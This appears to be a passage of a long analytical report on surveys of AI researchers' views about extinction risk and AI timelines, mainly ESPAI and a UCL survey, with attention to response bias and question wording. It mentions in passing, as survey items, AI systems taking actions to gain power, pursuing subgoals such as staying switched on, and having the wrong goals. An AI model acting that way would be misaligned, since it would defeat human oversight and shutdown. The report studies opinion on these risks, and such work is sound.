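The 5% median for extinction or disempowerment does not come from enthusiasts for AI safety. The most informative check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which suggests that people who work on AI safety for a living were a small part of the sample. The two lowest answers were "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, and "a little", for those with whom it had come up in conversation a few times. The respondents who chose these are unlikely to have taken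 part out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%, the same as everybody else's.

However, if people who can't remember ever thinking about the subject give the same answer as the whole sample, the answer can hardly owe much to expertise. It may be the number that educated people give when asked about a frightening possibility they can't rule out.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Few others can have read the questions and declined for that reason. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentions extinction. Some researchers who knew the earlier rounds may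 have declined for the same reason without opening it. In 2024, Grace invited nonrespondents to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them gave the likely consequences of such research as one of their reasons.

On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about half of all the researchers, and with any stronger bias the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts argues that massive bias is implausible, and it probably is, but a factor of 1.4 is not massive, and response rates differed by more than that between researchers in universities and in industry.

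Other conclusions would hold even if the response bias were strong. If people who gave 10% or more on the general extinction-or-disempowerment question were twice as likely to reply as other researchers, they would still make up about 31% of the field, compared with 47% of respondents. The survey is therefore good evidence that this concern is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the typical researcher's estimate is 5% rather than 2%.

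### The organizers' ties to the AI safety community

AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's work on AI, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on extinction, which they think comes at the expense of other issues.

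Grace answers that she has little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the survey's money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that while trying to bias the results. She also points out that she has written at length about the counterarguments to extinction from AI, and that her colleagues disagree with each other about the danger.

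The organizers registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized answers, which Adamczewski reanalyzed. This is good evidence against the suspicion that they skewed the results. But a funder can influence a survey without anyone being dishonest, by supporting people who already think extinction is worth asking about and who will then ask about it in four ways. The complaints about the questions themselves are more serious.

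Dietterich objects that respondents to some of the questions have to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He is right about the five-outcome question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. She should answer 10%, even though she thinks the overall chance of such an outcome from HLMI is only 2%. But the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question don't require this assumption, and their means were all higher, so the assumption can't be what makes the answers look alarming.

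Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that it leaves open how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be capable of and when this would happen. The loss-of-control version of the question got the highest answers of all. It specifies a cause, but too vaguely to answer his complaint, because we still don't know what respondents were picturing. The organizers separately asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below "even chance", although a prominent argument for extinction risk depends on it. Respondents may have had other routes to disaster in mind, or may not have considered how it would happen.

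Dietterich also doubts that most people answering such a survey carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather see money go to research that does. Grace more or less agrees, and thinks dedicated analysis of the issues would often be better than acting on the exact numbers. They disagree mainly about whether rough estimates are worth collecting in the meantime.

### How many people answered

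Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,637 (95%) answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 97% answered the five-outcome question. Some critics have claimed that only a handful answered the questions on extinction, possibly because the 100-year version has only 655 answers. The organizers had randomly assigned the other three quarters of respondents to the general and loss-of-control versions.

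AI Impacts also considers the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out before the end and another 5% who skipped the question were the least concerned people in the sample. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers given, which is still 5%.

The objection is therefore wrong for 2023. It is stronger for 2022, when only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, and more than a quarter of respondents didn't finish the survey. One small reservation about 2023 is that respondents had to answer the five-outcome question to continue, so its near-perfect response rate may include people who typed something just to reach the next page.

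### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

A respondent who answers 10% may mean a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that humanity survives but machines permanently control it, or the reverse. The survey can't distinguish the two. The five-outcome question doesn't separate them either, because it mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Grace lists this among the survey's real limitations. She chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. But she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the answers. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She also notes that the two words may bring quite different causes to mind.

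*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that respondents mostly had the same events in mind for "extremely bad" outcomes as for extinction or disempowerment, because the answers to the two questions were close. This argument is weak because the closeness is in the medians, and so many people choose 5% that medians at that number are a poor test. The means were further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16% for extinction or disempowerment.

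A separate forecasting tournament on threats to humanity gives some idea of the answer for extinction alone. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran it in 2022 and described it in a 2023 report. The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but there were few of them, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%. One would expect a lower figure than ESPAI's, because the tournament's questions had a deadline and did not mention disempowerment.

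This objection is correct, but it applies more to the headlines than to the survey. "A 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" is not a result of ESPAI. Separate questions on extinction and disempowerment would be an easy improvement.

### What a respondent means by 5%

Few people have much practice with very small probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 5% because it sounds small, even though it means one chance in twenty.

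The best evidence for this worry is an experiment in Karger and colleagues' tournament report. The participants were members of the public with college degrees, not AI researchers. One group estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the ordinary way. Another group first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

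This result is much more extreme than the framing effects in the timeline questions, and it's hard to believe that either group had a real estimate in mind. An empty percentage box suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100, while a list that includes death by lightning suggests that the question belongs with freak accidents. Participants got the examples and the new format together, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

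Neither group's answer is obviously better. The tournament's superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, are a rough benchmark because they have a lot of practice with small probabilities. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is less than a tenth of 5% but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million. If the superforecasters are about right, the usual format makes people's answers too high and the "1 in X" format makes them far too low. But they may be wrong, since nobody has a record of forecasting extinction from AI.

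AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the effect explains the researchers' answers. Someone who estimates 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Grace accepts that many people who answered 0% or 1% may have meant much smaller numbers, but correcting those answers wouldn't change the median and would hardly change the mean. Many respondents also answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant less than 1%. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared in only one study.

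The argument from the higher answers is the strongest of these. On the general version of the question, 47% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and few people with scientific training would write 10% for something they considered practically impossible. The argument about whole numbers is weaker because it depends on respondents having a precise tiny number in mind and having to round it. Many may only feel that the outcome is unlikely but can't be excluded, and 5% is a conventional way to express that.

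Grace also argues that the low answers were not the more considered ones, because people who had thought more about the subject didn't give lower numbers. Respondents who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. (The paper also has a more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%. But another of its tables gives that group a median of 5%, and the two can't both be right.) The organizers acknowledge that the difference may arise because being worried about AI leads people to think about it more.

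We don't know whether researchers would react like the college graduates. Their mathematical training may protect them to some extent, as the organizers suggest, but they still gave dates decades apart when a question mentioned occupations instead of tasks. Repeating the experiment with researchers, and randomly giving half of them the examples and the "1 in X" format, would test this. Varying the examples would also be useful, since a list of common misfortunes might push the answers up.

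## The 2024 survey, published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the fourth ESPAI in December 2024, fourteen months after the third. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, dates their publication to September 2026. In the meantime, people kept citing the third survey. For example, in a review published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues give 2047 as the year for a 50% chance of HLMI, although respondents to the fourth survey had put it at 2042 sixteen months earlier.

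AI Impacts summarizes the results in the subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The table shows Portfolio's figures for 2024 beside those for 2023. The 47% in the 2023 column is the average share across the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, weighted by the number of answers to each.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2047 | 2042 |
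| FAOL, 50% chance | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version: median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave 10% or more, all three versions | 47% | 51% |
| Most optimistic with faster AI progress | 38% | 34% |
| Most optimistic with the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic with slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Want more safety research | 70% | 72% |
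| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | 86% | 83% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about mass manipulation | 79% | 77% |

### Who was left in the sample

The organizers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. They received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, and then removed 472 people (23% of those who replied) whom they had invited by mistake. In the FAQ, Grace criticizes the O'Donovan survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires, so it is fair to ask how the exclusions affected her own survey.

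Removing answers from people who don't publish at these venues probably did little harm, because the survey is about people who do. It could have distorted the results only if the organizers let the answers influence whom they removed. Comparisons with the 2023 survey are a little less certain, because its list may have contained similar errors that nobody caught.

The mistake makes the response rate uncertain, because the 19,874 include the people invited in error, many of whom presumably never replied. The rate among real authors was nearly 13% if those people were half as likely to reply as the real authors, and about 9% if they were twice as likely.

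Either figure is below the 15% response rate of 2023. The drop matters more for trends than for single results, which already left out 85% of those invited in 2023 and now leave out about 90%. Suppose the organizers invite the same 1,000 researchers to two rounds, and nobody changes their mind in between. In the first round, 150 reply, and 70 of them (47%) put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Nineteen of those 70 and 31 of the other 80 don't reply the second time, which leaves 100 people, 51 of whom give 10% or more. The survey would show concern rising from 47% to 51%, as ESPAI does, only because 39% of the less worried people dropped out, compared with 27% of the more worried.

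Nobody knows whether something like this happened. Twelve people told Grace in 2024 why they had declined. Two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research, mentioning advocacy for slowing AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". From this tiny sample, Grace guesses that such objections could account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks this unlikely. Even if they did, she expects the effect on the results to be small.

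She is right about the mean but not about the new median. If a tenth of the nonrespondents stayed away for such reasons and would all have answered 0%, while the rest resembled the respondents, the mean would fall from 18.3% to about 16.7%. The share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%, putting the median back below 10%.

Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than the usual $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's. If the extra money brought in people who would otherwise have declined, and they answered the same way, there would be much less reason to worry about the 90% who didn't respond.

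### Earlier dates again

The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. This comparison is cleaner than the one between 2022 and 2023 because the organizers used the same six venues in both rounds. Chance probably doesn't explain the shift. If answers varied about as much as they did in the earlier comparison, samples of this size would leave a margin of error of three or four years. This rough calculation doesn't account for differences in who chose to reply.

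The wait until the 50% point fell by 27 years, from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey. The time between the two surveys accounts for eight of those years. The date itself moved 19 years earlier, with 13 of those years coming between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the series looks more like one large revision followed by a smaller one than a steady trend.

The FAOL date moved more, by 18 years, and the gap between the two dates shrank to 56 years, the smallest in any round. But both waits have become shorter, and the gap has grown in proportion to them, so the smaller gap doesn't show that researchers are becoming more consistent. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016, 3.9 times in 2023, and 4.1 times in 2024 (74 years against 18). The effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks is therefore about as strong as ever. According to Portfolio,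 the organizers still don't know why it is so large.

### A median that doubled

The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10% in 2024, twice the 2023 figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Both can be true of the same answers. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities, from lowest to highest:

0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75%

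The median is the sixth answer, 10%. The answers add up to 201, so the mean is 18.3%. The mean is nearly twice the median because the three highest answers contribute 150 of those 201 points. The example is close to the real distribution. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that 1%, 10% and 25% divide the 2024 answers into quarters, and these match the third, sixth and ninth of the eleven invented answers.

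If the sixth researcher had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would be halved to 5% and the mean would be 17.8%. Only one of the eleven people would have changed their answer, by five percentage points.

The median rose from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, apparently because the share of respondents giving at least 10% passed one half, as with the different versions of the question in 2023. Across the three versions, that share rose from 47% to 51%, an increase of four or five people in every hundred. Chance alone would seldom produce a change of that size in samples this large, but uneven dropout could, as in the example with 1,000 invitations.

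So the answers support a modest rise in concern, and reporting that researchers now see twice the risk would be misleading. The same caution would apply if the median fell back to 5% in the next round. The share giving at least 10% and the mean are better for tracking changes, because neither depends on which side of the halfway point a few people fall.

About a quarter of respondents (26%) gave a probability of at least 25%, and about another quarter gave 1% or less. Hanania is right that an outsider can't treat 10% as a consensus, but he goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. Roughly three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which is a very high probability for a catastrophe of this kind. One reader commented on his article that the disagreement may matter less than it seems, because people should try to make the danger far smaller whether the chance of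 extinction is 2% or 17%. This is a fair point about where to direct research, but it is less helpful for deciding how much economic growth or medical progress to give up, since that depends on how large the danger is.

### Preferred pace and everyday harms

Portfolio's three figures for the preferred pace of AI progress over the next five years add up to 97%, a gap too large to come from rounding. Respondents may have had another option, or one of the figures may be wrong. Changes of three or four points since 2023 are therefore weak evidence that opinion shifted, and the safest reading is that researchers were still split about evenly between faster, slower and unchanged progress.

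Respondents who preferred slower progress may have wanted a bigger slowdown in 2024 than in 2023, if the figures are right. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, while the total for slower progress hardly changed. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, 15.6% of respondents chose "much faster", three times as many as chose "much slower".

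Many of the 72% who wanted more safety research would also have been most optimistic with faster progress. Respondents who chose the current pace or slower, together with the missing 3%, make up only 66% of the total. At least 6% must therefore have chosen faster progress and also wanted more safety research, and the real figure is probably much higher.

It is also hard to infer researchers' views on regulation from their estimates of the probability of disaster. Another reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some low estimates probably assume governments will restrict dangerous systems in time. A researcher who answers 2% for that reason may think regulation is essential, while someone who answers 20% may think it hopeless. The survey's question about extinction or disempowerment doesn't specify what respondents should assume about policy.

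False information was again the leading concern for the next thirty years, followed by the manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about each of three other risks: dangerous groups getting powerful tools, authoritarian control and growing inequality. Only 46% and 43% were as concerned about the two scenarios in which AI has the wrong goals. None of the leading concerns had grown since 2023, and most had shrunk by a point or more. Respondents are therefore unlikely to have simply become gloomier about everything, because that would have raised these ratings along with the estimates for extinction or disempowerment.

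### Answers from December 2024

The answers were 21 months old when the results came out, so they don't reflect the models of 2025 and 2026. The share wanting more safety research barely moved between the last two rounds and may well be much the same today. But the HLMI date moved by 13 years in one interval of fourteen months and by five years in the next. If it had kept moving at the slower rate, researchers asked in September 2026 would have said about 2035. There is no particular reason to expect that rate to continue, but the estimate shows how far the published date could be from current opinion.

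The Cybernews poll of October 2026 gives a hint of more recent views. Playtech reports that 26.2% of the 103 respondents thought AI systems could already improve themselves, meaning that they could help build better versions that continue the process with little human involvement. Another 21.4% expected this within two years. About 55% wanted frontier development slowed or suspended, compared with the 34% in ESPAI who preferred slower progress. But the questions and samples differed, so the gap is at best weak evidence that researchers have become more cautious since 2024.

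### Researchers who no longer publish

The organizers warn that their sample doesn't represent the whole AI industry. They think it probably contains too few people from the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues. Someone who spent 2023 training a large model and published nothing about it wasn't invited. Frontier-company researchers who were invited may also have been less likely to respond, as industry researchers in general were in 2023.

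Frontier staff would probably have given earlier dates. In their interviews with 25 researchers, Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical than people at frontier companies about explosive growth, in which AI that automates AI research speeds up its own development. (By contrast, Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both biases could be present at once, and they would partly cancel out.)

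Adding the missing frontier staff would not change the HLMI date by much, though. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the sample but are absent, and would on average give HLMI a 75% chance by 2042, compared with 50% for everyone else. Including them would raise the combined probability for 2042 to 52.5%. In the 2023 forecast, the curve rose by about two percentage points a year before it reached 50%. At that rate, the HLMI date would move a little more than a year earlier.

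The missing company staff matter more if they know something the others don't. Of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, researchers elsewhere will more often have to base their forecasts on systems weaker than the best in existence. Sending more invitations to conference authors wouldn't help, and giving company staff their proper share of a large sample would help only slightly, because their answers would barely change the average. Reporting their answers separately, as Müller and Bostrom did with their four groups, would be more informative. Readers would then have to judge how much of any difference came from knowledge and how much from the optimism that may have led people to join these companies.

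## The O'Donovan survey, which let researchers name their own concerns

In December 2024, 51% of ESPAI's respondents gave human extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%. A few months earlier, a team at University College London (UCL) had asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% wrote about existential risk. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The same people could have produced both results, even though they seem to contradict each other, because the questions are so different.

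### Attitudes instead of forecasts

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they didn't ask for dates or probabilities because such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and disagreement that are normal in science. They also complain that ESPAI's question about extinction leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. ESPAI's organizers don't go as far as claiming privileged knowledge for their respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they write only that familiarity with the technology helps researchers make "educated guesses".

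The complaint about hidden uncertainty is only partly right. Someone who answers 10% is expressing uncertainty, and ESPAI's published answers show enormous disagreement. Quoting only the median hides that disagreement, but quoting only the 3% hides just as much. The complaint about other ways of seeing the risks is stronger, because ESPAI asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, but its organizers wrote the list.

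Based on earlier sociology of technology, the UCL team also expected the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and they believe their results support this. The survey was a poor test, though, because it had no group one step removed and could only compare researchers with the British public, using older polls. On a question about training data, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public.

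### Finding 4,260 researchers

The team found researchers through arXiv, a website where people post papers, often before peer review. They chose it because researchers at companies and public bodies use it too. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language), then emailed a random 99,516 of their 165,226 authors. Researchers needed only one article to qualify, so the population is broader than ESPAI's and includes social scientists who study AI and engineers who only use it.

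Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The questionnaire was only in English. More respondents worked in the UK (11%) than in China (8%), which is very unlikely to reflect where AI researchers work.

AI Impacts criticized the survey in October 2025, after the team's first report but before the paper came out. It compared the survey's 4% response rate with ESPAI's 15%. The UCL paper reports a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The table shows the share of invited people who reached each stage of the two surveys.

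| | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 7.6% | 18% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | 14% |
| Included in the analysis | 4.3% | 15% |
| Payment | none | $50 |

ESPAI therefore did between two and four times as well, depending on the stage.

AI Impacts also objected that the team hadn't explained how it chose the population, and had apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The paper largely answers the first objection. On the second, it explains that the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which left 4,260 of 5,318. It would be odd if a fifth of the people who finished the survey had refused to let the team use their answers. Perhaps the software sent those who refused straight to the end and counted them as finished, in which case the team lost no answers. The paper doesn't break down the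 exclusions, so this is a guess.

The criticism about non-response bias mostly stands. The team sent two reminders, but paid nobody and reports no comparison between people who responded and people who didn't. They acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Still, the best-known result could hold even if the bias were quite strong. If people whose main worry is existential risk were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

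### Benefits, responsibility and training data

Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 poll of the British public, 28% saw more risks than benefits. On another question, 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

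Researchers and the public agreed more about harms. From a list, both groups most often picked false information, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction for researchers and worse customer service for the public. These comparisons are rough, since the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later than the public. But the team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the others on any major issue.

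Two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for those systems' real-world effects. Yet nearly a quarter of the open answers were about other people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. The team sees some evidence of a division of labor in which scientists take responsibility for research and society takes responsibility for its uses. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report, found that researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", and disagreed with the public about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

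Only a quarter of respondents thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Many wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator, including 47% of academics and 43% of people in industry, compared with 37% of the British public. But excluding "don't know" answers, the figure is about 49% for both academics and the public.

### How 3% and 51% fit together

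Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 filled in the text box about their greatest worry. The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand into 51 categories, putting each answer in up to three. The table shows the four largest categories and five that relate to advanced AI or its safety.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
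| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Suppose a researcher is almost certain that fake videos will damage elections, and also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. When the UCL team asks what worries her most, she writes "fake videos", because she expects them soon and has already seen some. When ESPAI asks her for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, she writes 10%. The same views put her among the 97% in one survey and the 51% in the other.

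Suppose 51 of 100 researchers would answer 10% or more, and three of those 51 are the only ones who worry most about existential risk. This group would match both published results. The results would conflict only if more people named existential risk as their main worry than thought it at all likely.

The question format made a large difference in the UCL survey. When researchers could pick several harms from a list, 77% picked misinformation and fake news. When they had to name one worry, 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation. The 3.4% figure for existential risk therefore doesn't show that the other researchers are unconcerned about it, just as the 8.8% figure doesn't show that 91% of AI researchers are unconcerned about fake news.

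One could reasonably object to this reconciliation that a 10% chance of human extinction is far worse than fake videos, so anyone who believes in it should name it first. People don't always name the worst danger first, however. Someone asked what bothers them about driving may mention traffic jams, though they know that crashes kill people. Still, the objection has some force, because researchers who had thought hard about a 10% chance of extinction would probably mention it fairly often. The low figure therefore suggests that many of ESPAI's answers are not beliefs that researchers regularly have in mind. This fits the 2023 finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

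The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. An answer about losing control of AI could go under "alignment and control", and one about humans losing power under "disempowerment", although ESPAI's question covers both. The five categories in the lower part of the table add up to 12%. The true combined share is between 4% and 12%, since one answer can count in several categories, and some answers under "alignment and control" may be about everyday errors. "Malicious use" might also include people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, but too few respondents described the misuse they had in mind to tell.

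Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote an article about the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The subtitle goes too far, because the question measured only what concerned people most. She is more careful in the text, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and mentioning the larger group who worried about control or alignment.

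An open question records only a person's first choice, so it can't distinguish someone who considers extinction impossible from someone who ranks it a close second. It also favors whatever people have read about recently. A question about a named event doesn't show how that event ranks among a person's other worries, or whether they would have thought of it unprompted. It may also make the event seem more plausible or important than they had thought. Asking the same people both questions, with half getting the open one first, would show how large these effects are.

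Researchers' concerns differed with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10% about hype. Of all respondents, 51% considered AGI inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% were neutral, but the team did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive.

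### Will scaling lead to AGI?

Another survey asked how AGI might come about, again without a date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to write a report on 17 topics, and surveyed its community for the report. The panel included Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in ESPAI. AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people responded, 67% mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America.

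O'Donovan and colleagues quote the best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. 77% said designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly.

The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, 36% public perceptions of AI, and 31% robots and other AI with a body. The published percentages on ethics and safety, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, fit a group of 160. If the questions on AGI were about as popular as these topics, roughly 150 to 260 people chose to answer them.

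The respondents may also have been unusually fond of older methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. People with that view would naturally doubt that larger neural networks are enough. The field has moved toward neural networks, so the AAAI sample is a poor guide to what the builders of large models think.

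The result is ambiguous even for the people who answered. Someone could tick "unlikely" whether they saw a 20% chance of success or a 1% chance. "Current approaches" might mean only making models larger, or also training them to reason step by step, which companies were already doing when the survey took place. People can also doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon, as some respondents to the Cybernews poll did. The 76% is therefore evidence of doubt about one route to AGI, but only weak evidence about when researchers expect it.

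### American experts and the American public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 1,013 US-based experts with 5,410 American adults. The experts were much more positive:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
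| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

In both groups, the 38% not counted in the last two rows were equally excited and concerned or gave no answer. The groups differed mainly in whether the rest were more excited or more concerned.

Pew's public sample is of much higher quality than its expert sample. Pew recruits its public panel by random sampling of home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population. In August 2024, 91% of the panel members it contacted responded, though this rate excludes everyone who had refused to join the panel. Pew had no reliable description of the whole population of experts to weight their answers by, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who responded. The true figure for all experts could differ from 56% by a fair amount, but it would take an extreme bias for it to be as low as 17%.

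The experts' optimism is harder to interpret. They may know more about what AI can do, may have chosen the field because they liked it, or may expect to benefit more than a typist or translator would. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would give other people a reason to become more optimistic.

The Pew experts resemble the respondents to the other surveys. In 2023, 68% of ESPAI's respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 54% of the UCL sample thought AI had more benefits than risks. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but ESPAI's respondents don't look gloomier than the other two groups, which suggests that the survey didn't attract mainly pessimists. People who are broadly positive about AI can still have serious worries. Both of Pew's groups feared that government regulation would not go far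 enough, and wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives.

### Concern and familiarity with safety research

Field (2025) ran a small survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to try to explain why some researchers worry about catastrophe and others don't. It is separate from the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship program he took part in. About 10% (111 people) answered, and 24 of them stopped partway through. The percentages he gives for their jobs fit a total of 86 people, and the safety researchers' average scores fit a group of only seven.

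Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can find the warnings exaggerated and still want researchers to take the danger seriously. We therefore learn little about a respondent's views from either answer alone.

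Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. More than 40% also said they had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea from machine learning theory rather than safety research.

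People who knew the safety concepts were more concerned on average. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 15% is only three or four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

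Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is at least as plausible that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field also recruited safety researchers, who know the terms from their work, and most of them chose that work because they were concerned. Including them makes the connection between familiarity and concern look stronger. The similar pattern among ESPAI's 2023 respondents is open to the same doubt.

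In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for skepticism, one might expect a good explanation to change more minds. But only about 22 people read each text, which took under five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

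## Expert panels that forecast repeatedly or in rounds

Each round of ESPAI surveys mostly new people, so a shift in its forecast dates may come from the change in respondents rather than from people changing their minds. A standing panel largely avoids this problem because the same people answer every time. Organizers can also ask the panel about events only months away and score the answers, and the dates for some of those forecasts have already passed.

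### Who is on the panel

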